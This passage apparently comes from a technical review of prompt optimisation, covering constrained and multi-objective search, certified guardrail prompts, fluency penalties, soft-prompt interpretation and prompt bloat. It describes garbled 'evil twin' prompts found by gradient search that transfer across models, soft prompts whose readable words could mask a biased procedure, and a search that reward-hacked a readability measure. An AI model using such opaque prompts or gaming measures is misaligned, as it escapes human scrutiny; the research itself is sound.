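$$\Delta(x) = \min\{\max(\tau - \mu_2(x),\; \mu_1(x^*) - \mu_1(x)),\; \mu_2(x^*) - \tau\}$$

The first part measures how clearly $x$ loses, either by breaking the constraint or by scoring lower. The last term is the winner's margin over the threshold. If B had a safety of 0.951, the search could easily reject it by mistake, however poor the other candidates were. In the example, the smallest gap is the 0.01 by which B is more accurate than D. Halving a gap means the search needs about four times as many evaluations.

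The experiments tested prompts for writing short summaries, with brevity as the constraint and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, as the main score. With 100 candidate prompts, GENSEC recovered over 80% of the score of the best prompt that met the constraint on CNN/DailyMail, which contains news articles, and over 90% on XSum, which pairs documents with one-sentence summaries. A baseline that gave every prompt the same number of runs recovered 20% to 50%. A chosen prompt that broke the constraint counted as zero. The baseline had at most about ten runs per prompt, so it probably often chose one that had met the constraint in those runs only by luck.

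Those figures come from the two most favourable of four combinations of model and dataset, and a prompt counted as feasible if it reached 90% of the threshold. GENSEC's advantage was smaller in the other two combinations. The study doesn't test safety constraints, where a 10% shortfall could matter a great deal.

Li and colleagues offer GENPSI for people who want the whole front. It uses the same rounds but eliminates prompts according to how clearly they are on or off the front. It recovered about 90% of the front's hypervolume, compared with the low to mid 80s for equal sampling. With two objectives, hypervolume is the area covered by rectangles drawn from zero to each prompt's pair of scores. This percentage can be high even when prompts on the front are missing. In the four-prompt example, B alone covers 94% of the area that A, B and C cover together.

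### What a threshold guarantees

A prompt that passes a safety threshold in testing may still fail it in use, because its score is an estimate. Suppose B's safety of 0.97 comes from a test in which 3 of 100 answers were unsafe. The engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true unsafe rate is below about 7.6%, and this doesn't show that B meets the 5% limit. If 30 of 1,000 answers were unsafe, the bound would be about 4%, and B would pass.

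In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply the limit to this kind of bound instead of the estimated average. They optimise prompts for a model that screens messages, maximising the share of harmless messages it lets through while limiting the share of harmful ones it misses. Their simpler procedure generates 20 prompts and tests them on separate data. It requires stronger evidence for each prompt because testing more prompts increases the chance that one passes by luck. If none passes, it returns nothing, which happened in four of 12 settings. A second procedure uses the test results to guide further rewriting, with safeguards against overfitting to them, and found a prompt in all 12.

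Every prompt that passed stayed within its limit on fresh data. However, with one model and dataset, tightening the limit on missed messages from 30% to 10% cut the share of harmless messages let through from 86% to 58%. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the average miss rate is within the limit for messages like those in the test data. This guarantee no longer holds if the mix of messages changes, the company replaces the model, or attackers adapt to the filter.

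A threshold on an average doesn't guarantee anything about a single output, even if the average is measured perfectly. If exactly 97% of B's answers are safe and it gives 100,000 answers a day, about 3,000 of them will be unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which trains models instead of searching for prompts, notes that its constraint also holds on average and not for each response.

Averages also don't show how bad the worst outputs are. A prompt whose answers all score 0.04 for toxicity has the same average as one whose answers score 0 in 96% of cases and 1 in the rest. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) therefore also sets limits on the worst part of the distribution. In its example, a company requires 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of outputs have a toxicity below 0.05. This would rule out many erratic prompts, but it still allows 7.5% of outputs to be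 arbitrarily toxic. To control individual outputs, a system has to check each one before anyone sees it or acts on it. Dong and colleagues say that their method does not replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions.

### Cost and length as objectives

A longer prompt costs more every time the model reads it, so several methods search for a Pareto front of accuracy and length. They usually use NSGA-II, a general-purpose evolutionary algorithm. It sorts candidates into layers, where the first layer is the Pareto front, the second is the Pareto front of the remaining candidates, and so on. It keeps the best layers, and if only part of a layer fits, it prefers candidates that are unlike the others.

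Câmara, Luz and colleagues (2025), in *MOPrompt*, used NSGA-II to shorten prompts for classifying Portuguese film reviews. With Sabiazinho-3, the search found an 11-token prompt that classified 97% of reviews correctly, as accurate as the 16-token prompt from a search for accuracy alone. With Gemma-2B, a 12-token prompt reached 85% accuracy and a 19-token prompt reached 87%. The longer prompt included a question about whether the opinion was positive or negative, followed by a redundant clause about approval and disapproval that the shorter one left out. The study used the same 100 reviews to search and to report results, so the accuracy figures are probably too high. Saving five tokens also makes little difference when every call includes a whole film review.

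Prompt length is an incomplete measure of cost, because the wording also affects how much the model writes. Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, measure cost as

$$c = w_{\text{in}} \times \text{input tokens} + w_{\text{out}} \times \text{output tokens}$$

with weights taken from market prices. For Mistral-3.2-24B these were \$0.08 and \$0.32 per million tokens. At those prices, 500 tokens of input and a 50-token answer cost \$56 per million calls. If a shorter prompt cuts the input to 100 tokens but leads the model to reason for 400 tokens, the cost is \$136.

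MO-CAPO extends CAPO, an earlier cost-aware method that used a fixed penalty for length and is unrelated to Dong and colleagues' method of the same name. It tests each new prompt on small blocks of examples, comparing it as testing proceeds with the most similar prompt on the current front, and stops if the new prompt is worse on both accuracy and cost. A typical prompt needed about 90 runs instead of 300, which let the search try up to 5.7 times as many candidates on the same budget.

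Across three models and four tasks, MO-CAPO found better sets of prompts than an NSGA-II baseline in eight of 12 cases. The baseline did best in three cases, and the unoptimised instructions did best in one. To simulate real users, the comparison covered many possible preferences between accuracy and cost, choosing a prompt from each set for each preference and scoring it on test data. MO-CAPO's most accurate prompts did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of the earlier CAPO or GEPA, so also searching for cheaper prompts did not clearly reduce accuracy.

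When Büssing and colleagues set the price of input tokens to zero, input length more than doubled on one task and more than tripled on the other. Setting the price of output tokens to zero left output length almost unchanged on the first task and changed it erratically on the second. A search can shorten a prompt directly, but it has much less control over the length of the answers.

### Fronts over objectives and fronts over examples

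GEPA keeps a Pareto front over validation examples, all scored on a single measure, and uses it only to help choose which prompts to rewrite. Büssing and colleagues therefore class GEPA as a single-objective method. A prompt could be on GEPA's front because it alone solves one difficult problem, even if another prompt is more accurate, safer and cheaper on average. A Pareto front over objectives contains prompts with different trade-offs between those objectives, and the user receives all of them.

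*MAGE* replaces GEPA's Pareto front with one over accuracy, brevity and safety, while *MoMHa* (2026) optimises accuracy, safety and token use together. Experiments with *MAGE* suggest that such a front needs enough candidates to be useful. When each round produced three new prompts, their accuracies were too similar for Pareto selection to make much difference. With five new prompts per round, average accuracy on hard arithmetic problems rose from 39.3% to 55.6%.

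This is weak evidence about Pareto selection. The test with five candidates used only three runs, whose results had a standard deviation of 17.5 points. A search that tries more prompts also has more chances to find a good one, whatever its selection rule. The unoptimised starting prompt scored 62.4%.

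## Keeping token-by-token search readable

Methods such as GEPA produce readable prompts because a language model writes them. AutoPrompt and RLPrompt instead pick tokens one at a time from the whole vocabulary, and often produce gibberish. Researchers have tried to prevent this with regularisers, which are terms or rules that favour natural text.

### Why the best string is rarely language

Readable text is a tiny fraction of what a token-by-token search can choose from. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) report in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that 12-token passages from a large text collection have an average log-perplexity of 3.7. This is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely tokens at each step, so there are very roughly $40^{12}$, or $2 \times 10^{19}$, plausible passages of this length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $2 \times 10^{56}$ strings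 of 12 tokens, so only about one in $10^{37}$ reads like ordinary text.

The task score doesn't reward readability. Readable prompts may do far better on average than random strings, but the search looks for the single best string, and unreadable strings are so much more numerous that the best is probably among them. Changing one token at a time also makes it hard to return to readable text. Thompson and colleagues point out that if a word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone usually ruins the text, even when changing both would improve it.

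### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that affect a model in the same way as an ordinary prompt. They measured the difference between a readable prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\ln P(d \mid p^*) - \ln P(d \mid p)\right]$$

Here $d$ is a response that the model gives to $p^*$. The divergence is the average drop in the log-likelihood of such responses when $p$ replaces $p^*$, and it is zero only if the two prompts make every response equally probable. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the search can ignore it. Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each readable prompt and looked for the $p$ that maximises

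$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} \ln P(d_i \mid p)$$

The search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is closely related to AutoPrompt and also uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens. For comparison, GPT-4 took the same responses as input and generated prompts that could have produced them.

| Source | Prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Describe the star formation process. | 0 |
| GPT-4 | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 |
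| Search | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Original | Name two ways to aerate soil. | 0 |
| GPT-4 | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 |
| Search | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

A divergence of 4.4 means that a typical response to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable under the new one. At 16.3, it is about 12 million times less probable. The soil example suggests why the garbled prompt can do better than a sensible paraphrase. GPT-4's paraphrase leaves out the request for two ways, while the garbled prompt contains "ways" and "két", Hungarian for "two".

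Melamed and colleagues ran this comparison on 100 prompts with Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens came closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestion 54% of the time. Searches that started from one of GPT-4's suggestions came closer than the suggestion itself 92% of the time, but they turned good English into gibberish because each step improved the match.

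Many of these prompts also work on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 prompts optimised on Vicuna-7B to other models, and GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original request. It gave the top rating to 71 responses from Vicuna-7B, 75 from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. The prompts therefore can't depend entirely on quirks of one model's weights. Recognisable fragments such as "aerate soil" probably explain much of the transfer, though the study doesn't isolate their effect.

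### A fluency penalty on the twins

A fluency penalty charges a prompt for being improbable under a language model. Melamed and colleagues added one to their search, which then minimises

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(d_i \mid p) - \gamma \ln P(p)$$

The paper prints a plus sign before $\gamma$, which would reward improbable prompts and must be a misprint. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to natural wording. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the originals less well. The search without the penalty found the closer prompt 70% of the time. The penalised prompts still beat GPT-4's suggestions 81% of the time.

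The prompts from the penalised search were still hardly readable. For "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", it returned "WHERE6 cantre cityzystitz divent more eco GreeZcaptx". Melamed and colleagues also tried removing the roughly 15,000 of Vicuna's 32,000 tokens that didn't appear in a sample of English text. This got rid of the foreign scripts without a significant change in the match, but the search still joined pieces of English words into nonsense, returning "conserplaninger eco'(friendly jak porei cities.," for the same question.

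### What the gibberish contains

Parts of an unreadable prompt make sense once its effect is known. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 ten-token strings that made the model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did. They deleted tokens one by one and tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones.

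The last token mattered most. It usually led naturally into the continuation, and nearly every replacement ruined the result. In 73% of the strings, at least one token made no difference and was probably there only because the search had to fill ten places. Some of the other tokens were keywords with a few related substitutes, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers that had to be there but could be almost anything. The researchers looked at each string together with its continuation and marked the tokens that seemed important. Those tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest.

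More surprisingly, when the researchers treated the Wikipedia passages the same way, they could delete an average of 61% of a passage's tokens without changing the continuation. Most phrases in these well-formed prompts did nothing in the models tested. The share may be quite different for a system prompt, because continuing an encyclopedia article is a much looser task than following instructions.

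Models still process the two kinds of prompt differently. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that most tokens in optimised prompts are rarer in the training text than those in natural prompts. Classifiers can also distinguish the two kinds using only a small part of the model's internal activity. Similar outputs therefore don't prove that the model reached them in the same way.

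### When the words don't describe the prompt

Soft prompts raise a different problem because they consist of vectors. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that an obvious way to read them, replacing each vector with the token whose own vector is nearest, can produce almost any text.

They trained soft prompts to do one task while staying close to the vectors of an unrelated text $t$:

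$$\text{loss}(p) = \text{task loss}(p) + 0.01 \times \text{distance}(p, t)$$

The 62 texts included instructions for other tasks and random sentences. Averaged over these texts, the constraint reduced accuracy by between 0.6% and 2.3% on five classification tasks. On four of the tasks, the nearest tokens matched the chosen text with a word-level F1 of at least 94%. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The nearest tokens of a prompt for rating film reviews read as a line of computer code.

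Texts that correctly described the task lowered accuracy by 1.6% on average, about as much as the irrelevant ones. The loss was smaller in larger models. On one task, the constraint lowered accuracy by 1.2% with the smallest version of GPT-2 and by 0.2% with the largest.

Each token has a region of vectors that are nearer to it than to any other token. These vectors all convert to that token, but the many layers of a large model can turn small differences between them into very different behaviour. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt could discriminate against a minority even though its nearest words describe a fair procedure.

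A model trained to translate soft prompts into text does better than replacing each vector with its nearest token. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on thousands of soft prompts paired with descriptions of their tasks. For a soft prompt that sorted sentences into drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, the translator wrote "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo". When its translations were used as prompts, they kept on average 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

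This is real progress, but it wouldn't help much with the job-applicant example. The translator learned to produce the description of the task each soft prompt was trained for. If a prompt had also picked up a bias, that training wouldn't teach the translator to include the bias in its description.

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two requirements. A prompt's text is scrutable if a person can understand it, and faithful if it reflects the prompt the model receives. The words nearest to a soft prompt can be scrutable but unfaithful. A hard prompt avoids this mismatch because the model receives the same tokens the person reads, which is a good reason to keep the search on real tokens throughout.

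### How FluentPrompt searches

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, combined real tokens with a fluency penalty in a method called FluentPrompt. It gives every prompt an energy, where lower is better:

$$\mathcal{E}(p) = -\lambda_{\text{task}} \ln P(y \mid p, x) - \lambda_{\text{fluency}} \ln P(p), \qquad \lambda_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{fluency}} = 1$$

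The first term is the task loss, which falls as the correct label $y$ for input $x$ becomes more probable. The second term falls as the prompt becomes more probable.

Ordinary gradient descent would start with the prompt's vectors $e$ and repeatedly move them a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the energy. It tends to settle in the first dip it reaches. Shi and colleagues wanted a varied collection of good prompts to study, so they added random noise $z$, which turns gradient descent into Langevin dynamics:

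$$e_{i} = e_{i-1} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{E}(e_{i-1}) + \sqrt{2 \eta \beta_i}\, z$$

If $\beta$ stays fixed and the steps are small, this process visits each point with a probability proportional to $\exp(-\mathcal{E}/\beta)$. Substituting the energy gives

$$\exp(-\mathcal{E}/\beta) = P(y \mid p, x)^{\lambda_{\text{task}}/\beta} \times P(p)^{\lambda_{\text{fluency}}/\beta}$$

The search therefore spends most of its time on prompts that both solve the task and read like natural language. FluentPrompt lowers $\beta$ from 1 to 0.0001 as the search runs, so it explores widely at first and later stays near the best prompts it has found.

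These vectors would soon drift away from real words, so FluentPrompt adds a projection. After every update, it replaces each vector with that of the nearest token:

$$e_{i} = \text{Proj}\left[e_{i-1} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{E}(e_{i-1}) + \sqrt{2 \eta \beta_i}\, z\right]$$

A small step now has no effect, because the projection returns the vector to the token it came from. The search has to jump from token to token, so the formula for how often it visits each prompt is only approximate.

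### What FluentPrompt found

Shi and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 large, a model from 2019. One task was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The model reads the prompt, the sentence and the words "It was", and the test checks whether it finds "positive" or "negative" more probable as the next word. These are some of the five-token prompts:

| Search | Prompt | Accuracy | Perplexity |
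|---|---|---|---|
| None | (empty) | 66.5% | – |
| No noise or fluency penalty | "Compl disgusting", stray symbols, "Rated jer" | 87.6% | Over 1,000,000 |
| FluentPrompt | Kubrick, "The Shining | 87.5% | 13.1 |
| FluentPrompt | "disappointing.", a blank line and a quotation mark | 84.4% | 4.1 |

The first two optimised prompts have almost the same accuracy, although one is nonsense and the other names a director and his film. At least on this task, some natural text works about as well as the best gibberish, so a search that prefers natural text need not lose much accuracy.

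A separate comparison used ten-token prompts and averaged over several searches. It set the fluency weight to either zero or 0.003.

| Task | Log-perplexity, weight 0 | Log-perplexity, weight 0.003 | Accuracy, weight 0 | Accuracy, weight 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 13.75 | 9.86 | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 14.32 | 10.44 | 75.3% | 86.4% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 15.04 | 10.13 | 74.6% | 76.4% |

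A weight of 0.003 can still affect the search because the two terms have very different sizes. If a change raises the prompt's log-likelihood by 100 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), the energy falls by $0.003 \times 100 = 0.3$. The search will accept this change as long as the task loss rises by less than $0.3 / 0.997$, or about 0.3 nats. A rise of that size would cut the probability of the right label from 80% to 59%. On SST-2, the fall in log-perplexity from 13.75 to 9.86 amounts to about 39 nats over ten tokens, which would offset a rise in task loss of at most 0.12 nats.

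Accuracy rose on all three tasks when the penalty was added. The penalty may have kept the search from overfitting, or simply kept it away from poor regions of the search space. On Amazon, the unpenalised prompts did no better than an empty prompt, which scored 75.8%. The comparison slightly favours the penalty because it uses a weight of 0.003, the best of the five that Shi and colleagues tried.

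The penalised prompts were still mostly unreadable. A log-perplexity of 9.86 corresponds to a perplexity of about 19,000, so 'Kubrick, "The Shining' is one of the method's best results and far from typical.

### Fluent is not the same as explanatory

'Kubrick, "The Shining' is a prompt for telling good reviews from bad, though a reader wouldn't guess that from its wording. Shi and colleagues found two properties that the effective prompts shared.

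One is that they correct the model's bias towards certain labels. Suppose GPT-2 gives "positive" a probability of 80% and "negative" 20% for the neutral text "This is a movie review". It will then label many mildly negative reviews as positive. Starting the prompt with "disappointing" makes "negative" more probable for every input, which brings the two labels closer to balance. Across all the prompts from the search, a more even split on the neutral text correlated with higher accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.61 on SST-2, 0.75 on Amazon and 0.43 on AGNews.

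Effective prompts also relate to the subject of the task. Shi and colleagues had GPT-3 continue each of the ten best SST-2 prompts, and counted words such as "film" and "director" in the prompt and continuation. The average count was 23.4, compared with 1.3 for random sentences.

They then ran a search that used no labels and optimised only for these two properties. Its prompts reached 88.2% on SST-2, about the same as the search with labels. This is good evidence that the labelled search had mostly found ways to balance the model's answers and establish context, and little or nothing about how to judge a review. A person could learn this only from the tests, since the text of the prompt doesn't show it.

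Shi and colleagues found no prompt that stated its task. They suggest this is because GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so instructions had no special value as prompts. A search on a current model might find more prompts that do state the task, but the fluency term would still reward a film title as readily as an instruction.

### Why RLPrompt prefers odd tokens

Adding perplexity to the objective worked much less well with RLPrompt, the reinforcement-learning method of Deng and colleagues. Patel and colleagues tested this combination on SST-2 with DistilGPT2, another small model.

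| Prompt length | Reward | Accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | Accuracy and low perplexity | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 | Low perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 | Accuracy only | 78% | Platform Offline Remote Student Station… |
| 15 | Accuracy and low perplexity | 69% | Site Site Site Manager Manager Manager… |

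The penalty lowered accuracy by about ten points and produced nothing a person would call readable. The search reward-hacked the readability measure, perplexity, by repeating words. Repetition easily lowers perplexity because a model that has just seen "Manager" three times assigns a high probability to it appearing again.

In *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable*, Choi, Bae and colleagues (2024) trace RLPrompt's odd choices to how it estimates the value of each token. RLPrompt's policy network is a small frozen language model with a few trainable layers. These layers output a vector of 768 numbers, which a fixed table converts into values for about 50,000 tokens. Training can adjust only those 768 numbers, so it cannot fit all the token values accurately.

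The fit is best for tokens that the policy often chooses, because they count most in training. It has large errors for the many tokens that the policy rarely chooses, and some of them get values that are far too high. RLPrompt then tries those tokens much more often than it should.

### How PIN filters them out

Choi and colleagues' method, PIN, makes two changes, one of which is to filter the tokens it can choose from. Before each choice, the unmodified language model ranks all tokens by how likely they are to come next, and PIN keeps only the top 10,000, which removes about 80% of the vocabulary. Filtering alone didn't work well, because 10,000 values are still far too many for 768 numbers to fit.

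The second change concerns how PIN turns values into probabilities. RLPrompt uses softmax, which gives a token with value $v_i$ a probability proportional to $e^{v_i}$. This is never zero, however low the value. PIN uses sparsemax:

$$\pi_i = \max(v_i - \tau, 0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \pi_i = 1$$

Suppose four tokens have values of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −1.0. If only the first two get any probability, then $(2.0 - \tau) + (1.5 - \tau) = 1$, so $\tau = 1.25$. The other two values are below 1.25, so they get zero, as assumed.

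| Value | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is modest with four tokens but much larger with a full vocabulary. If we add 10,000 tokens with a value of −5, each is very unlikely under softmax, but together they take 83% of the probability, so the policy would mostly choose tokens with very low values. Sparsemax still gives them zero probability.

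PIN averaged 82.8% accuracy on seven classification datasets with few training examples, compared with 81.6% for RLPrompt and 67.5% for handwritten prompts. Most of its lead over RLPrompt came from two datasets, AG's News (82.6% against 77.5%) and Subj, which separates subjective from objective sentences (85.1% against 82.2%). PIN did slightly worse on one dataset. The filter therefore removed most of the vocabulary without reducing overall accuracy, whereas accuracy fell ten points when Patel and colleagues rewarded low perplexity. However, the two studies used different task models.

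The evidence on readability is thinner. It comes from a separate task in which the methods searched for text that matches an image, and GPT-4V, a model that can read images, rated how understandable the text was from 1 to 5. On three sets of ten images, PIN averaged 2.29, 3.60 and 3.40. PEZ, a gradient-based method, averaged 1.70, 2.10 and 2.10, and RLPrompt scored 1 on all three. PIN is clearly an improvement, but much is still unclear in text that scores around 3, and no people rated the text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that PIN doesn't guarantee grammatical sentences.

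### Searching for text that activates a feature

Some researchers use the same kind of search to study a model's internals. They choose a neuron, an internal unit whose activation (a number) depends on the input text, and search for text that maximises its activation. If the text is readable, it may show what the neuron responds to.

Thompson and colleagues' method for this, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

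$$L_\lambda(p) = f(p) - \lambda \times \text{log-perplexity}(p)$$

where $f$ is the activation. The best value of $\lambda$ varies from neuron to neuron and nobody knows it in advance, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once and works as follows:

1. It starts with eight random 12-token prompts.
2. For each prompt, it uses gradients to shortlist 512 replacement tokens at every position, and makes 32 variants that each change one token.
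3. It scores all 256 variants, and keeps the best one for each value of $\lambda$.
4. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt and starts again from that one, which helps it escape dead ends.

After 300 rounds, the user gets a Pareto front of activation and fluency. These are four of the prompts it found for a neuron in Pythia-12B:

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Best of the four when $\lambda$ is |
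|---|---|---|---|
| STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 0.13 | 30 | Above 3.9 |
| Quest™ is the newest hit on TV, streaming online or | 2.55 | 56 | 0.65 to 3.9 |
| Museum™ is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 3.18 | 148 | 0.11 to 0.65 |
| UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA | 3.54 | 3,596 | Below 0.11 |

Anyone who had fixed $\lambda$ at 5 would have concluded that the search had failed. The last step along the front multiplies the prompt's perplexity by 24 but raises activation by only 0.36. The readable prompts suggest that the neuron has something to do with lists of media outlets, though four related examples are not enough to be sure.

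Thompson and colleagues looked at another neuron in more detail. It responded strongly to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". It also responded strongly to combinations like "ie example, if", which hardly anyone would write, so a search through existing text would probably miss them. At a log-perplexity of 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens of text.

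This neuron also shows how the method can mislead. Activations above 5 nearly always came from phrases about examples, but many unrelated texts produced activations up to 5. The highest-scoring prompts reveal only what the neuron responds to most strongly. Across 60 searches from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single weak result is little evidence about the neuron.

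### Does the text have to be fluent?

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested whether the fluency penalty helps in this kind of search. It searched for text that activates latents, patterns of internal activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to separate. Many latents respond to a single recognisable thing, such as references to Marvel films.

ADAPT, a method from Cardoso and colleagues, first builds prompts by adding likely next tokens, then improves them by swapping tokens. It keeps several groups of prompts apart so that one early success doesn't take over, and applies a fluency penalty mainly towards the end. In tests on 486 latents from the model Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT produced a higher activation than EPO on 79% of the latents and a higher activation than GCG on 70%. GCG, which has no fluency penalty, also beat EPO on 63%. Cardoso and colleagues attribute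 this partly to their setup, in which GCG ran six independent searches per latent while EPO's prompts tended to become variants of one another.

To isolate the effect of fluency, they ran GCG on 50 mostly difficult latents with fluency penalties of different strengths. Heavier penalties lowered activations, which should have risen if the penalty guided the search away from dead ends.

A penalty might still be worthwhile if it made the results easier to understand. Three people, one of them an author, rated prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches known examples). A penalty of 1.0 did not significantly improve the ratings of GCG's prompts. ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than GCG's, with or without the penalty. For plain GCG, higher activation correlated with higher ratings (0.645). Apparently, it helped the raters most when the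 search had found the right pattern, whether or not the text around it made sense.

The raters saw a written explanation of each latent and examples that activate it, so they had an easier job than someone who reads a prompt without context. The study tested only one penalty strength on people, and ADAPT's own late penalty may have contributed to its better ratings. The result also probably doesn't extend to instructions. A rater can identify a latent that responds to "syn" from a string that repeats "syn" among random symbols, but a person needs whole sentences to understand the instructions in a system prompt.

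## Keeping prompts written by a language model short and general

Candidate prompts written by a language model are nearly always grammatical, so a fluency penalty has little to correct. The usual problem is that they grow too long. In each round, the optimiser model sees some failures, and the easiest way to address a failure is to add a rule. After a dozen rounds, the prompt may be several times its original length, repeat itself, and contain rules that help with only one training example.

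*ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts from its own method with GEPA's on seven benchmarks. Its prompts were shorter, averaging 1,004 characters against GEPA's 1,878, and more accurate (74.7% against 70.9%). All the searches began with deliberately bad prompts, such as "Refuse to answer", so the result may not hold for searches that start from a decent prompt.

Liu and colleagues blame the growth partly on how few errors GEPA processes at a time. They estimate that, with three errors per round, GEPA needs about 15 rounds for a 95% chance of encountering every kind of error. Until then, it may write several rules for errors with the same cause. ESPO gives the optimiser model all the training errors at once and has it sort them into three to seven patterns. It then generates candidate prompts in four ways. One merges rules without lengthening the prompt, and another softens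 or removes rules that the model applies too often.

Asking the optimiser model to be brief isn't enough to keep prompts short. The instructions in *SAGE* (2026) tell it to avoid bloat, but also to keep every existing rule. On FiNER, a task about labelling figures in financial reports, the prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens of rules for telling similar labels apart, and the gains carried over poorly to the test set. Prompts from two rival searches levelled off at about 3,000 tokens. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, SAGE produced the shortest prompts, at about 1,500 tokens, because its analysis of the failures found a specific problem to fix.

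### Broad rules and narrow rules

*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a broad rule with a narrow one for a task of counting the objects in a list. The broad rule tells the model to list each item before giving the total, and the narrow rule tells it to count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits. The broad rule helps with every list. The narrow rule helps only when the list includes tomatoes, but the model has to read it every time.

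They define the inefficiency of a prompt as its length multiplied by the narrowness of its rules:

$$I(p) = |p| \times (1 - \bar{s}(p))$$

Here $|p|$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average scope of its rules. A rule's scope is its average relevance to the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 100-token prompt with four rules that apply to every input has an inefficiency of 0. If a search adds 100 tokens containing four more rules that each apply to 2% of inputs, the average scope falls to 0.51 and the inefficiency rises to $200 \times 0.49 = 98$.

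Under the formula, a long, rambling prompt scores 0 if all its rules are broad, and a three-word rule affects the average as much as a whole paragraph. These oddities matter little in practice because TextReg never computes the formula. It counts the tokens, but the scope of a rule is hard to measure, so a language model judges whether each edit made the rules narrower, broader or neither.

### How TextReg controls each rewrite

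TextReg works from written critiques, as TextGrad does, and adds three steps to each round:

1. **Filtering the feedback.** A language model sorts each critique into one of three types: a general fix, a patch for one case, or a comment on style. It passes on only the general fixes, after removing names and numbers. TextReg also keeps a list, the RuleBank, of the rules it has accepted and how often each has come up. A critique that matches a frequent rule is more likely to pass.
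2. **Checking the last edit.** TextReg checks whether the prompt grew by more than 20%. A language model also compares the old and new prompts, and treats each new rule as a patch unless there is evidence that it applies more widely. If the prompt has become too long or too narrow, the model writes instructions for compressing it, generalising it or both.
3. **Guiding the next rewrite.** The optimiser model receives the filtered critique along with any such instructions, and tries to follow both in a single edit. If it can't, the critique takes priority.

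The tomato rule would probably fail at the first step. If several critiques were about misclassified foods, the optimiser model might instead add a rule to decide each item's category before counting.

This filter could also discard rules that people need. In the complaints example, "Goods that arrive broken count as product" is fairly narrow, but it states a convention the model could not otherwise follow. The RuleBank helps only if the same correction comes up repeatedly. Fu and colleagues tested TextReg mainly on logic puzzles and arithmetic, which contain few arbitrary conventions like this.

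### From three objects to seven

To test whether the prompts were general, Fu and colleagues optimised them on puzzles about three objects and tested them on puzzles about five and seven. In one type of puzzle, the model works out the order of objects from clues, and in the other it tracks who holds what after a series of swaps. They also optimised prompts on one set of school maths problems and tested them on two other sets.

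GPT-4o wrote the prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B answered the training questions. Four other small models answered the test questions, so the prompts had to work on new models as well as new problems. Each search used 36 training examples, and the results are averages over four searches.

TextReg scored higher than TextGrad in 23 of the 24 combinations of four models and six test sets. The largest gain was 11.8 points, on five-object ordering puzzles with Phi-3.5-Mini, where TextReg scored 57.9% and TextGrad 46.1%. On the maths problems, the gains were below one point for three of the four models.

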